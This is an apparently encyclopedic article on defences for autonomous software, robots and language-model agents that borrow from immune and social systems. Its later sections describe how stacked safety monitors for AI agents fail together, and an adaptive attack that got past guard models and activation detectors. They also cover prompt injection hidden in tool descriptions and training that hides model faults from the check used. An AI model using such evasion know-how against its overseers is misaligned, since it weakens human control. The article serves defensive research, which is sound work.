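# Defence and restraint in autonomous software and robots: principles borrowed from immune and social systems

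## What engineers borrowed from immune and social systems

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human instruction. Its builder has to decide how it should defend itself against attack and malfunction, and how it should hold back, because a defence that shuts down healthy machines or strikes the wrong target can do more harm than the attack. Since the early 1990s, some engineers have taken ideas for both defence and restraint from the vertebrate immune system. Others have looked to human societies, where people restrain one another through rules, penalties and the expectation of reciprocity. These ideas range from cutting an infected machine off the network to writing programs that switch themselves off unless they keep receiving permission to run.

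### The immune system in outline

The body's outermost defence is a set of barriers. Skin covers most of the surface, stomach acid destroys much of what an animal swallows, and mucus in the lungs traps much of what it breathes in. *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) also includes the body's temperature and acidity, which make it hard for some pathogens (bacteria, viruses and other organisms that cause disease) to live there.

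A pathogen that gets into the body triggers the innate response, which starts within minutes or hours. Marshall, Warrington and colleagues (2018) explain in *An introduction to immunology and immunopathology* that this response has no memory of earlier infections. It is also general, in that scavenger cells swallow both debris and invaders. The *Primer on the Immune System* also lists the isolation of diseased tissue as an innate defence.

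The adaptive response is slower and specific. It relies on lymphocytes, white blood cells whose receptors have largely random shapes and bind to whatever molecules fit. Some of these receptors would fit the body's own molecules, so lymphocytes mature in the thymus, an organ where most of the body's proteins circulate, and those that bind there die. The survivors ignore the body's own material ("self") and react to everything else ("non-self"). Engineers later copied this removal of self-binding cells under the name negative selection. When a lymphocyte binds to a pathogen, it multiplies with many mutations, and the descendants that bind most tightly multiply further. Some of these adapted cells persist as immune memory and can clear the same pathogen so fast on a second encounter that the host notices no symptoms.

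Cells can also die in an orderly way, a process biologists call apoptosis. Sterritt and Hinchey (2005), in *From Here to Autonomicity*, describe it as "death by default", meaning that a cell is programmed to destroy itself unless it keeps receiving chemical "stay alive" signals. They link this to cell division, where a single cell that fails to stop dividing can start a tumour. This is a computer scientist's simplification, since immune cells can also trigger apoptosis from outside the cell, but engineers adopted this version.

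Immune responses kill healthy cells along with infected ones, and in extreme cases they harm the body more than the pathogen would have. Autoimmunity is when a defence harms the system it protects. Two kinds of restraint keep it rare. Tolerance is a defence's failure, by design, to respond to something unfamiliar but harmless. Suppression weakens or ends a response that has already begun. A T-cell (one type of lymphocyte) that has found a match also needs a second signal before it can kill. Anil Somayaji, one of the computer scientists who started borrowing ideas from immunology, concludes from this in *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis* (2007) that the immune system resembles a thermostat more than an army, because it holds pathogens down to a level at which the body's cells can go on living instead of destroying them regardless of the harm to the body.

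Immunologists disagree about the immune system's main task, so engineers who copy it are taking a side in a live dispute. *Immunological Inspiration for Building a New Generation of Autonomic Systems* (Hart, Davoudani and McEwan, 2007) describes three views. In the textbook view, which became dominant in the 1970s, the central task is to distinguish self from non-self. This view has trouble explaining some facts, such as the frequency of autoimmune disease and the failure of pregnant women to reject the foetus. Irun Cohen holds that the system's job is to maintain the whole body, with defence as a special case. In Polly Matzinger's danger model, the system responds to damage, regardless of where the cause came from.

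### Norms, penalties and reciprocity

A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour that the members of a group uphold themselves. A penalty is a disadvantage that the group imposes on someone who breaks a norm, and a graduated penalty starts small and grows with repeated violations. Reciprocity means answering help with help and harm with harm. It can sustain cooperation between parties without a common ruler, but it can also produce escalation, in which each side's response provokes a stronger one from the other.

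Some designs draw on both immune and social systems. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks*, by Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, adds a third layer around the innate and adaptive ones. This layer is modelled on healthcare, in which society provides antibiotics and vaccination campaigns when the body's own defences fall short. In computing, it consists of national response teams that exchange threat intelligence and insurers that attach security conditions to their policies. The software evaluated in the paper belongs only to the innate layer.

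### How the borrowing began

Computer attacks had biological names before defences did. The term "computer virus" dates from the 1980s, when defences had names like "firewall" and "patch". Immune-inspired virus detectors appeared in the early 1990s. In 1997 a group at the University of New Mexico set out the wider programme in a magazine article, *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997), and the *Principles* paper. *Principles* starts from the premise that nobody can prove a working system secure, because security policies and the programs and configurations that implement them all contain mistakes, and vendors and users keep changing them. The immune system also consists of unreliable parts and makes errors, yet it keeps most people alive for seventy years or more. Somayaji and colleagues therefore sketched a computer in which every running program counts as a cell, and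 "lymphocyte" programs watch the others and can slow, suspend, kill or restart any that behave abnormally.

IBM launched its autonomic computing initiative in 2001 to build systems that configure, heal, optimise and protect themselves. Each component would have a manager program that monitors and adjusts it in a continuous loop. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) lists autonomic computing among the ideas that drew on the immune system. But Sterritt and Hinchey, writing four years after the launch, trace it to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. Their account is closer to the event and fits the name.

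Swarm robotics developed in the same decade, usually using insect colonies as its model. A swarm is a large number of simple robots or programs that coordinate through local interaction, without a central controller.

In the 2020s engineers extended these borrowed principles to agents that run on large language models. Such agents can call tools, keep memories and exchange messages with other agents, and an attacker can use each of these abilities to compromise them. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-layer "immune tower" as a defence, with layers ranging from tamper-resistant hardware at the bottom to vaccines that agents share at the top.

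The field has had a poor reputation for much of this time. In 2007 Somayaji reported that security researchers took biological terms in a new paper as a sign of poor work. He disliked this rule of thumb but said it was generally right.

### Three claims that an analogy can carry

The claim that a defence "works like an immune system" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others.

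1. Origin: the natural system suggested the design. This is a claim about history, and the designers' own account usually settles it.
2. Shared mechanism: the design goes through the same steps as the natural system. Checking it means comparing the two step by step.
3. Inherited success: the design works because the natural system does. For this to hold, the mechanism has to match, and so do the threat and the standard of success.

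Banu (2026) takes an intermediate position in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, using category theory to describe genes and the capabilities of software agents in one mathematical language. He claims that their interfaces correspond (what each takes in and gives out, and how the pieces connect) but denies that the underlying mechanisms are the same. This claim is reasonable, but without further evidence it does not show that a design will work in software because it works in biology.

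Software diversity was inspired by biology, but its success in computing depends on how attacks use memory. One exploit can compromise a million computers running identical software, much as one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop variety. With that comparison in mind, Forrest, Somayaji and David Ackley proposed in 1997 to make each copy of a program slightly different. Many attacks corrupt a program's memory and work only if the attacker knows where code and data are stored. The researchers inserted padding between stored variables so that an attack written for one layout would fail on another. Later systems shuffled the memory layout more thoroughly, and by 2007 Windows Vista and many Linux distributions included a form of this.

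The idea did come from biology, at least in the 1997 proposal. Yet Somayaji, who co-wrote it, says the solutions "are not biological at all". Diversity in living things comes from sexual reproduction, death and the splitting of species, none of which happens when a program's memory is shuffled.

The success of diversity in nature does not show that shuffling memory layouts will protect a particular computer. Shuffling protects a machine because the attacker does not know its layout. Natural diversity does not depend on secrecy, since a person's full genome can be read from a lost hair, and it protects the population rather than the individual. Each person has only a few types of the molecule that displays fragments from inside a cell to passing lymphocytes, and is vulnerable to pathogens whose fragments those types cannot carry. Other people have other types, so one pathogen is unlikely to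 evade everyone's defences. Shuffling gives computers a similar collective protection, because a worm written for a single memory layout will not take over all of them. But the owner of one server needs to know whether an attacker can discover that server's layout, and the long survival of vertebrates is not evidence about that.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The same mismatch between populations and individuals recurs throughout the subject. Natural selection can favour a defence that fails to protect many of the animals that carry it, as long as enough of them reproduce. *Engineering an Immune System* (Forrest and Hofmeyr, 2001) repeats a caution common among researchers, that selection guarantees only solutions that work well enough, not perfect or minimal ones. But a hospital needs its own records protected, and losing them is no less harmful because other hospitals kept theirs.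 Cells within a body are also expendable in a way that computer parts traditionally were not, since a body can lose a thousand cells without noticeable effect, but one corrupted bit can crash a machine.

This second difference has shrunk since Somayaji pointed it out, because much software now runs in containers, small sealed packages that an operator can destroy and restart from a clean copy in seconds. Engineers have in effect made the parts disposable, as the biological idea requires. TNO's self-healing software depends on this, with spare copies carrying the load during a restart.

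A deeper problem with borrowing apoptosis, the self-destruction of cells, is that it relies on shared genes. Almost every cell in a body carries the same genes, and only eggs and sperm pass them on. A skin cell that destroys itself for the good of the body therefore loses no chance to pass on genes to offspring. Fifty copies of one agent under one owner are in a similar position, although identical copies also share every weakness. But if an agent shares a network with agents from rival companies and shuts itself down for the network's good, its owner bears the loss and has a reason to disable the mechanism. Norms and penalties look like a better model than apoptosis for such agents.

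Pathogens adapt by blind variation. They do so quickly, because bacteria reproduce about every twenty minutes and humans about every twenty years. A human attacker can instead get a copy of the defence, test attacks against it in private, and strike once something works. Forrest's group faced this problem early. In 1996 they published a detector that learned which short sequences of requests a program normally makes to its operating system, and flagged any others. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto described mimicry attacks, which do their damage using only sequences the detector has learned as normal. According to Somayaji, the detectors that other researchers then built to resist mimicry generally caught fewer attacks or raised many more false alarms.

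An attacker may also target the defence itself. Gijsen and colleagues found that an intruder inside one of their containers could observe details of the surrounding infrastructure, and concluded that the monitoring tools would need their own access controls.

Somayaji and colleagues thought the most important difference between immune systems and computer security was probably that the immune system only has to keep the organism alive, whereas computer security also has to keep data secret. Restarting an infected container removes the intruder, but any customer list the intruder has already copied remains exposed.

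### Four grades of evidence

A principle's success in an immune or social system is weak evidence that it will work in software or robots, so each borrowed principle needs separate evidence. That evidence comes in four grades.

1. Argued only: the authors describe a design and give reasons for it, without testing it.
2. Simulated: someone has run or solved a model of the design, with attackers and timings that the modeller chose.
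3. Tested on real machines or networks: the actual software or robot ran, under conditions that the experimenters arranged.
4. Observed in deployment: the defence ran in ordinary use, against faults and attackers that nobody had arranged, and someone recorded what happened.

Shen and colleagues' paper belongs in the lowest grade despite its equations. They define an "autoimmunity rate", the share of harmless behaviour that a defence blocks, and say its ceiling should typically be between 1% and 5%. They also use differential equations to describe how infection spreads among agents. But the percentages are design targets, and the equations contain no measured values. They call the work conceptual and say they have not yet run large-scale experiments, which fits poorly with their closing claim that the system is "not merely a metaphor".

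Gijsen and colleagues attacked real containers ten times in each of two scenarios, with two attack-and-repair cycles per run. Their software detected every attack step and wiped the malicious code every time. Detecting the first step took three to four seconds on average, and a restart took nine to ten. The conditions were favourable, however, because the target was a web application deliberately made vulnerable for practice and the team wrote the attack scripts by hand.

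Their other main result is that, with four copies of the application, an average of at least three can stay up and uninfected if the defence checks often enough, which meant every three seconds in the most aggressive attack scenario. The team never ran the four copies but calculated this result with a Markov model, which works out how much time a system spends in each state from the average rates at which it moves between states.

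On the real machines, Kubernetes (the platform that manages the containers) began to delay further restarts after exactly five, a built-in precaution against programs that crash repeatedly. The model omits this delay and uses a start-up time of ten seconds throughout, so its availability figures apply to a long attack in which the sixth restart is as quick as the first.

Deployment is the hardest grade to reach, and a product launch is not enough. HP sold routers with a "virus throttle", which limits how fast a machine can open new connections. This shows that HP thought its customers would tolerate the throttle, but we would need records from the networks that used it to know whether it slowed any real outbreaks.

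## Layered defence

A layered defence puts several different safeguards between a threat and whatever it could damage, so the threat has to get past all of them. Security engineers also call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines it as a way to keep a system safe even if some of its protections fail. In vertebrates, the skin, the innate immune response and the adaptive immune response form such a defence.

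Redundancy differs from layered defence, though many designs combine the two. It means keeping several copies of one safeguard, so that the others keep working when one breaks. If three servers run the same virus scanner and one loses power, the other two will keep scanning, but none of the three can catch a virus that the scanner does not recognise. Catching that virus requires a safeguard that works differently.

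### The argument for layers

The argument for layered defence assumes that every layer misses some threats, which hardly anyone disputes, and that the layers miss different threats. If both are true, few threats get past every layer.

"Different" usually means statistically independent, so a threat that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other threat to get past the next. The chance of a threat getting past every layer is then the product of the layers' miss rates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of threats together let through 0.1% of threats (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

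Now suppose that half of each layer's misses share one cause, such as an encoding that none of the three layers can read. The 5% of threats that use this encoding all get through. Each layer also misses another 5% for its own reasons, but those misses almost never coincide, so the total is about 5%, fifty times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently. Adding a fourth layer that cannot read the encoding would barely reduce this total, whereas if all the layers were independent, a fourth would cut 0.1% to 0.01%. Testing each layer separately cannot distinguish the two cases, because each layer misses 10% of threats in both.

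For two layers that face the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share that gets past both:

$$P_{\text{both}} = m_1 m_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{m_i - m_i^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations that follow from them, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. If each layer misses 10%, the formula gives a combined miss rate of 1% when the correlation is zero and 5.5% when it is 0.5. Correlation makes the second layer less valuable, but 5.5% is still better than the 10% that one layer would miss, and a second layer helps as long as it catches anything the first one misses. It is a mistake to test the layers separately and rely on the product of their miss rates, because that product is the combined miss rate only when the correlation is zero.

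### A defence that the software cannot switch off

Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same component. If every safeguard runs as software on one machine, an attacker who takes control of that machine may be able to disable them all.

Avizienis (2006), in *An Immune System Paradigm for the Assurance of Dependability*, proposed avoiding this by giving each agent a defence made entirely of hardware. He compared the agent's hardware to the body, its software to consciousness, and the defence to the immune system. The defence would work without help from the software, as the immune system works without conscious control. He wanted one in every agent because self-organising agents keep changing partners, which makes it impractical for them to diagnose one another as conventional distributed computers can in fixed groups.

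The design has four kinds of controller chip, which Avizienis calls nodes:

- An adapter node sits beside each processor or other component. It collects error signals and passes recovery commands back.
- A monitor node receives the error signals and looks up the right response in permanent memory.
- A decision node compares the outputs of several processors and takes a vote. This allows an agent to run differently written programs side by side, so that a mistake in one of them shows up as a disagreement.
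- A startup, shutdown and survival node controls the power. It has its own backup supply and stays on throughout the system's life.

The defence also signals to neighbouring agents whether its own agent is healthy, recovering or failed. If the agent fails, the defence shuts down all its outputs and leaves a permanent failure signal.

Avizienis used redundancy inside this layer. Each adapter or decision node is a pair of copies that check each other, and three monitor nodes vote, with spares available. Identical copies protect against a broken chip, but any design mistake is present in all of them. He therefore suggested building the copies to different designs, although he thought the logic was simple enough to verify completely.

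Avizienis pointed out one remaining weakness, which is that an attacker could shut the system down using the power commands that the agent's software can send to the monitor node. There is probably a second, because a malicious program running on healthy hardware need not cause any error signals. The defence would then notice it only if the agent was also running a separate program for comparison. Avizienis named a system built on these principles, DiSTARS, but reported no test results, so his paper supports the design only by argument.

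### An immune layer on two robots

Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy lab, tested an immune-inspired layer on real machines. The layer was based on the 1996 detector from Forrest's group, which flags unfamiliar patterns in the requests a program makes to its operating system. Somayaji had since turned the detector into a Linux extension called pH (short for "process homeostasis").

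Amai, Walther and Somayaji (2005), in *An Immunological Basis for High-Reliability Systems Control*, reasoned that a new pattern might indicate an intruder, but also a broken part, a programming mistake or a human error. They added pH to a robot's existing error handling and called the combination "biologically-inspired defense in depth".

Their first robot, SandDragon, was a radio-controlled tracked vehicle with two linked bodies. The team put it on blocks in the laboratory and ran its control program repeatedly so that pH could learn what was normal. The number of patterns should have levelled off, but it kept growing for two reasons. The software that communicated with the rear motors contained a coding mistake, and pH was mixing the program's main sequence of requests with requests from routines that interrupted it at unpredictable moments. The profile became stable once the team fixed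 both problems.

They then compared normal operations with two deliberate faults. Starting up and shutting down produced no unfamiliar patterns, vigorous driving produced two, and printing a status list produced three. When the team stopped the operator's program, cutting the robot off from its driver, pH flagged about 800. But it flagged nothing when they interrupted communication with the rear motor controller, which ran two of the robot's four motors.

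Amai and colleagues inferred that pH had already learned the patterns this fault produced as normal. It may have learned them during early training runs, when communication errors with the same controller had occurred, but the team left this for further investigation.

During the motor test, however, the control program was printing its own error messages, so ordinary error handling caught a fault that the immune layer missed. The reverse had happened during training, when the growing number of patterns led the team to a coding mistake they had not known about. The second premise requires this kind of complementary failure, but two incidents are far too few to estimate how often the layers would fail together.

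On SandDragon, pH only alerted the operator. On an ordinary computer it also slows down a misbehaving program, but the team ruled this out because a delayed action can be catastrophic in a moving robot.

The second robot, Volant, had about a ninth of SandDragon's mass and a much weaker processor. The immune layer made its control code 42% larger but used less than 5% of the processor's capacity. Volant could not store what it had learned, so it had to learn its profile again each time it was switched on, which took about a minute. It flagged nothing new while the team drove it around. The team reported no deliberate faults on Volant, so the test shows that a small robot can run the layer, but not whether the layer would detect faults there.

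### Two designs for language-model agents

The "immune tower" that Shen and colleagues proposed for language-model agents has six layers, each with a biological counterpart.

| Layer | Biological counterpart | Function |
|---|---|---|
| L0: hardware trust root | DNA integrity and repair enzymes | Proves the agent's identity and shows whether anyone has altered its program or settings |
| L1: barrier immunity | Skin and mucous membranes | Cleans inputs and confines risky operations to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment |
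| L2: innate defence | Scavenger cells and natural killer cells | Checks behaviour against fixed rules and known signs of attack |
| L3: adaptive defence | Lymphocytes and antibodies | Produces a "vaccine" when the agent meets a new attack |
| L4: ecological governance | Surveillance between cells | Audits communication and trust between agents |
| L5: collective immunity | Memory cells and vaccination | Sends vaccines to other agents |

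The barrier operates before the model starts to reason. Shen and colleagues consider this essential because an attacker can hide instructions in the description of a tool, and the model may read that description before anything has checked it.

A vaccine produced at L3 can change the model itself. One kind is a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it runs. Engineers calculate it by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts, then use it to push the model away from harmful reasoning. Another kind is a small set of extra weights that operators can load or remove without restarting the model.

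These safeguards work in quite different ways, which favours the second premise, but they also depend on one another. Without L0 to authenticate the vaccines that L5 distributes, an agent could not tell a genuine vaccine from a forgery. Intelligence from L5 can also change the barrier's policies. These connections would help agents respond quickly, but a bad vaccine with a valid signature could weaken several layers on many agents at once. Shen and colleagues propose testing vaccines in simulation before release and auditing them afterwards. They describe empirical validation as "ongoing work", so it is not yet known how well any of this would work.

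The security company Kaspersky uses the name "Cyber Immunity" for a much more conventional approach. In its guidance on applying the approach to AI agents, summarised by IT-Online, Kaspersky advises developers to treat the language model and all outside data as untrusted, and to require a person to confirm any irreversible action. Developers should also keep the trusted computing base (the components that must work correctly for the system to be secure) as small as possible. Agents and their components should run in separate sandboxes or virtual machines, and the system should refuse any tool call that its policies do not allow.

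These principles take little from immunology beyond the name. They do not require the system to learn what a threat looks like or to remember an earlier one. Isolation and default denial are ordinary security principles, and they are useful however closely they resemble the body's defences. They also address the problem of shared dependence, since a small trusted base leaves fewer components whose failure could defeat every safeguard. Kaspersky recommends adding further layers around this core, including a firewall designed for AI, but IT-Online's account reports no test of the combination.

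### How often safeguards fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between five safeguards that check an agent's actions before they run. One was a list of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The test used 1,119 example actions, 560 of which the safeguards should have blocked.

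Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses had been independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Using judges from different companies made little difference, so the benefit of combining safeguards seems to depend on whether they work in different ways.

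Yang also calculated how many fully independent layers would give the same result as each combination:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

$P$ is the share of threats that every layer misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. With a judge's referrals to a human counted as misses, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers. The rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. All five safeguards together were equivalent to about 2.8, though this figure is uncertain because only two actions got past all of them.

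A safeguard's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule list's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. Yang also added either the rules or the fourth judge to each possible group of three judges. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had let through, while the fourth judge caught 22. If referring an action to a human counts as catching it, the rules caught 31 and the fourth judge caught 21. The value of a cautious judge therefore depends on whether someone is available to review its referrals.

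These results support mixing rules with judges, but they do not justify multiplying their miss rates. Yang detected no overlap between the rules and the judges in his main data, but his statistical test could not establish independence. On another research team's set of risky code, every safeguard missed most cases, and the rule-and-judge pairs fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. The rules also missed 53% of cloud and infrastructure actions, which they did not target, so they would let through about half of what the judges missed there even if the two were independent.

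Yang's examples were also fixed in advance, with no attacker adjusting to the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard in turn, though they tested chat models instead of agents. They put seven safeguards around two older models. On the main model, most of the protection came from one safeguard, a separate language model that screened prompts and responses, which cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the remaining five made no detectable difference. The screening model was weaker against a second kind of automated attack, which got past it 19% of the time.

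The correlation between the failures of any two safeguards, excluding the screening model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two separate runs of the attack with no safeguard present had a similar correlation, 0.62. Much of the overlap therefore came from the requests rather than from a weakness shared by the safeguards, because the model complied with some harmful requests more readily than others. Yang likewise found that difficult cases explained some of the overlap between his judges, but his estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on how he measured difficulty.

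Training can create overlap too. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) compares immunology, cybersecurity and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend) on twelve principles. Most are broad, such as having several kinds of defence and repairing damage afterwards. A more specific one, "strategic diversity", is that developers should not check a model with the method they used to correct it.

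Reis and La Cava illustrate this with a cleaner who turns on the ceiling light in a room full of insects. Most of the insects run under the sofas, and the cleaner removes those still in view. An inspector who relies on the same light then finds the room clean. Similarly, training a model to satisfy one test may move its faults to where that test cannot detect them. If so, a second check of the same kind adds little, however accurate it was before training. Reis and La Cava acknowledge that the three fields do not correspond exactly, and they offer no experiment of their own.

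Alotaibi and Ahmed found something similar under attack. A detector that read the main model's internal activity blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the prompts that the attack had optimised, because the attack had moved the detector's readings into the range for harmless prompts. This is a reason for caution about the steering vectors in Shen and colleagues' design, which also rely on a difference between the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts. However, steering a model is different from detecting an attack, so the vectors would need their own test.

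Extra layers also raise the number of false alarms, because any one layer can stop a harmless action by mistake. Three independent layers that each block 5% of harmless actions will together block about 14%. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from measurements of the separate safeguards that their full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83% when they ran it.

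## Telling harmful behaviour from normal behaviour

Most ways of restraining an agent require first deciding which agent needs restraint. An operator can isolate an infected machine only after working out which machine is infected, and a program that slows or shuts down misbehaving software needs some test of misbehaviour. Some restraints need no such test, such as a speed limit that applies to every agent. An agent that shuts down unless it keeps receiving permission does not need one either, but whoever sends the permission has to judge whether the agent should keep running.

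False alarms limit what a defence can safely do without a person's approval. In *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (2008), Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji argue that an all-or-nothing response, such as shutting down a machine, is unacceptable if there is even a small chance of a false alarm.

There are two basic approaches to detection. Misuse detection looks for signs of known attacks, so it usually misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection learns what normal behaviour looks like and flags departures from it. It can catch new attacks, but only if they look unusual, and a lot of unusual behaviour is harmless. The best-known immune-inspired detectors of the 1990s used anomaly detection, following the textbook view that the immune system distinguishes self from non-self.

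### Negative selection

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned the thymus's removal of self-binding lymphocytes into a method for noticing changes to a file. Their program treats the file as a long string of bits and cuts it into pieces of equal length, which are the self strings. It then works as follows:

1. Generate a random string of the same length as the self strings.
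2. Compare it with every self string, and discard it if it matches any of them.
3. Otherwise keep it as a detector. Repeat until there are enough detectors.
4. From then on, keep comparing the file with the detectors. No detector matched the original file, so any match means that something has changed.

Two strings match if they agree in at least $r$ neighbouring positions. Suppose the self strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and $r = 2$. The candidate detector 1100 is rejected because it ends in the same two bits as 0000, but 1101 is kept because it matches none of the self strings. Requiring complete agreement would make each detector nearly useless, since it could recognise only one string.

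The cost depends on $P_M$, the probability that two random strings match. For strings of $l$ bits it is approximately

$$P_M \approx 2^{-r}\left(\frac{l-r}{2}+1\right)$$

If someone replaces one self string with a random string, each detector fails to match the new string with probability $1-P_M$. The chance that all $N_R$ detectors fail is therefore about $e^{-P_M N_R}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable miss rate $P_f$ gives the number of detectors needed:

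$$N_R = \frac{-\ln P_f}{P_M}$$

A candidate becomes a detector only if it matches none of the $N_S$ self strings, which happens with probability $(1-P_M)^{N_S}$. The number of candidates that the program has to generate is therefore

$$N_{R_0} = \frac{N_R}{(1-P_M)^{N_S}}$$

One example uses 32-bit strings, a match length of 8 bits, 64 self strings and a 10% miss rate. The exact match probability is 0.0502, so the program needs 46 detectors. About 3.7% of candidates survive the comparison with self, so the program must generate about 1,240. When Forrest and colleagues ran this case 1,000 times with random strings, they needed 1,253 candidates on average. The detectors missed 12.4% of changes, somewhat more than the 9.4% predicted by the formula for 46 detectors.

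The number of detectors does not depend on the size of the protected file, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with it. With 640 self strings instead of 64, the formula gives nearly ten quadrillion candidates. Only about 4.3 billion different 32-bit strings exist, so if the self strings are random, there will almost certainly be no valid detector.

Making the detectors more specific avoids this. Forrest and colleagues recommend choosing a match length that makes $P_M$ roughly equal to $1/N_S$. For 640 self strings, that length is 13 bits, and by the formulas the program then needs about 4,100 candidates to get about 1,800 detectors. It has to store and check many more detectors, but it can find them.

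Real files were also much easier to protect than random strings. In one test, the team infected a DOS program of 655 self strings with a simple virus. With a match length of 9 bits, ten detectors caught the virus in all 100 trials. Producing those detectors took an average of 7,274 candidates, while the formula predicts about 100 million for random strings. The regularities in program code probably leave more of the possible strings free for detectors. The virus also changed about 76 strings, which gave the detectors many chances to detect it.

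The method does not detect deletions, and it suits only data that rarely changes. It also does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so a software update would set off the same alarm as a virus.

### Negative selection on a live network

Network traffic changes all the time, so a fixed set of detectors would soon be out of date. LISYS, the system Hofmeyr and Forrest describe in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, therefore replaces its detectors continually. It monitors connections between computers and encodes each one as 49 bits, covering the two addresses and the type of service. Self is the set of connections that normally occur. Hofmeyr (1999), in *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security*, calls the approach negative detection because the detectors describe what is absent from normal traffic.

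A new detector starts as a random string and is deleted if it matches anything in its first four days. If it survives, it lasts about two weeks on average. It raises an alarm only after ten matches, and its match count falls by about one a day, so scattered matches rarely trigger an alarm. A human operator then has a day to confirm the alarm. If the operator doesn't, the detector is deleted and replaced with a new random one. A confirmed detector can become a memory detector, which lasts much longer and needs only one match to raise an alarm.

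The test data came from 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days and removed traffic to web and file servers, which constantly communicate with unfamiliar computers and so have no stable normal pattern. They also had logs of seven real incidents on the network. Most were probes for weaknesses, and at least one had compromised a computer.

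In 30 simulated runs, LISYS detected all seven incidents and raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day. Researchers at the time considered anything under ten a day very low. The safeguards against false alarms made a large difference:

- Shortening the probation period from four days to half a day raised false alarms from 1.7 to 15 a day.
- Requiring ten matches cut false alarms nearly tenfold compared with requiring one.
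- Killing unconfirmed detectors cut false alarms to about a third.

Memory also helped the system recognise connections it had seen before. In a test with 1,000 made-up connections, it recognised 25% the first time they appeared and 75% when they returned 20 days later.

These results come from a simulation that drew normal connections at random, with fixed frequencies, from a set of recorded real traffic. A live network would produce legitimate connections that nobody had recorded, such as when an employee starts a new project or a department buys a new server, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher.

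In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman tested a simplified version of LISYS on new data from a six-computer network and got more mixed results. They recorded two weeks of normal traffic in November 2001 and then attacked the network with a standard security scanner. In the first group of five attacks, LISYS clearly detected a denial-of-service attack and an attack on a file server. They did not report detecting the other three, which targeted the firewall, remote logins and little-used services. The second group began with a stealthy scan, and LISYS missed the first half of it, but a full scan of the network's ports set off many alarms.

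They also cite an informal survey suggesting that even a perfect detector would catch at most about 40% of the common kinds of attack if it saw only the opening of each connection, because the rest leave no trace in that data. Better detectors would not remove this limit, since it comes from the data LISYS monitors.

### Gaps that no detector can fill

The strongest criticism of negative selection came from Kim and Bentley, who tried it on network traffic in 2001 and concluded that it had "severe scaling problems". They represented traffic as strings of 33 symbols, each with ten possible values. With a match length of 4, they failed to produce any valid detectors in a day. With a length of 9, they could produce detectors easily, but not enough to cover non-self.

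Balthrop and colleagues reply that this shows a poor choice of settings. With ten possible symbols, each increase of one in match length cuts the number of strings a detector recognises about tenfold, compared with about twofold for bits. Going from 4 to 9 therefore cut that number by a factor of about 100,000, and Kim and Bentley tried nothing in between. The 1994 formulas support part of this reply. For a 10% miss rate on random changes, a match length of 9 would require about 100 million detectors, but a match length of 5 would require about 8,800. It is unknown whether candidate detectors with a match length of 5 would have survived comparison with Kim and Bentley's traffic.

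When self is fixed, faster methods can produce detectors without the wasteful search through random candidates, and the computation they need grows only in proportion to the size of the data. These methods address the difficulty of generating detectors but still leave gaps in coverage, because some non-self strings have no valid detector.

Hofmeyr and Forrest call a non-self string a hole if every detector that could match it would also match a self string. Take three-bit strings with a match length of two, and suppose that 010 and 111 are self. The string 011 is non-self, but any detector that matches its first two bits also matches 010, and any that matches its last two bits also matches 111, so negative selection would discard every detector that could find it. Any non-self string made by joining overlapping pieces of self strings is a hole.

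Holes may explain why, in the later LISYS study, even thousands of detectors with a match length of 12 bits covered only about 90% of the strings that had not appeared in training. The larger LISYS design reduces the problem by having each computer rearrange the 49 bits in its own way before looking for matches. Two strings that share a run of bits on one computer may not share one on another, so the computers have different holes. In simulation, this improved detection of intrusions that resembled normal traffic by up to a factor of three.

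### Short sequences of system calls

A detector can also keep a list of normal patterns and flag anything not on it. This avoids the search for valid detectors. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, did this with system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. Immunology inspired their method, but they said that it did not use negative selection. Sandia later put the method on its two robots.

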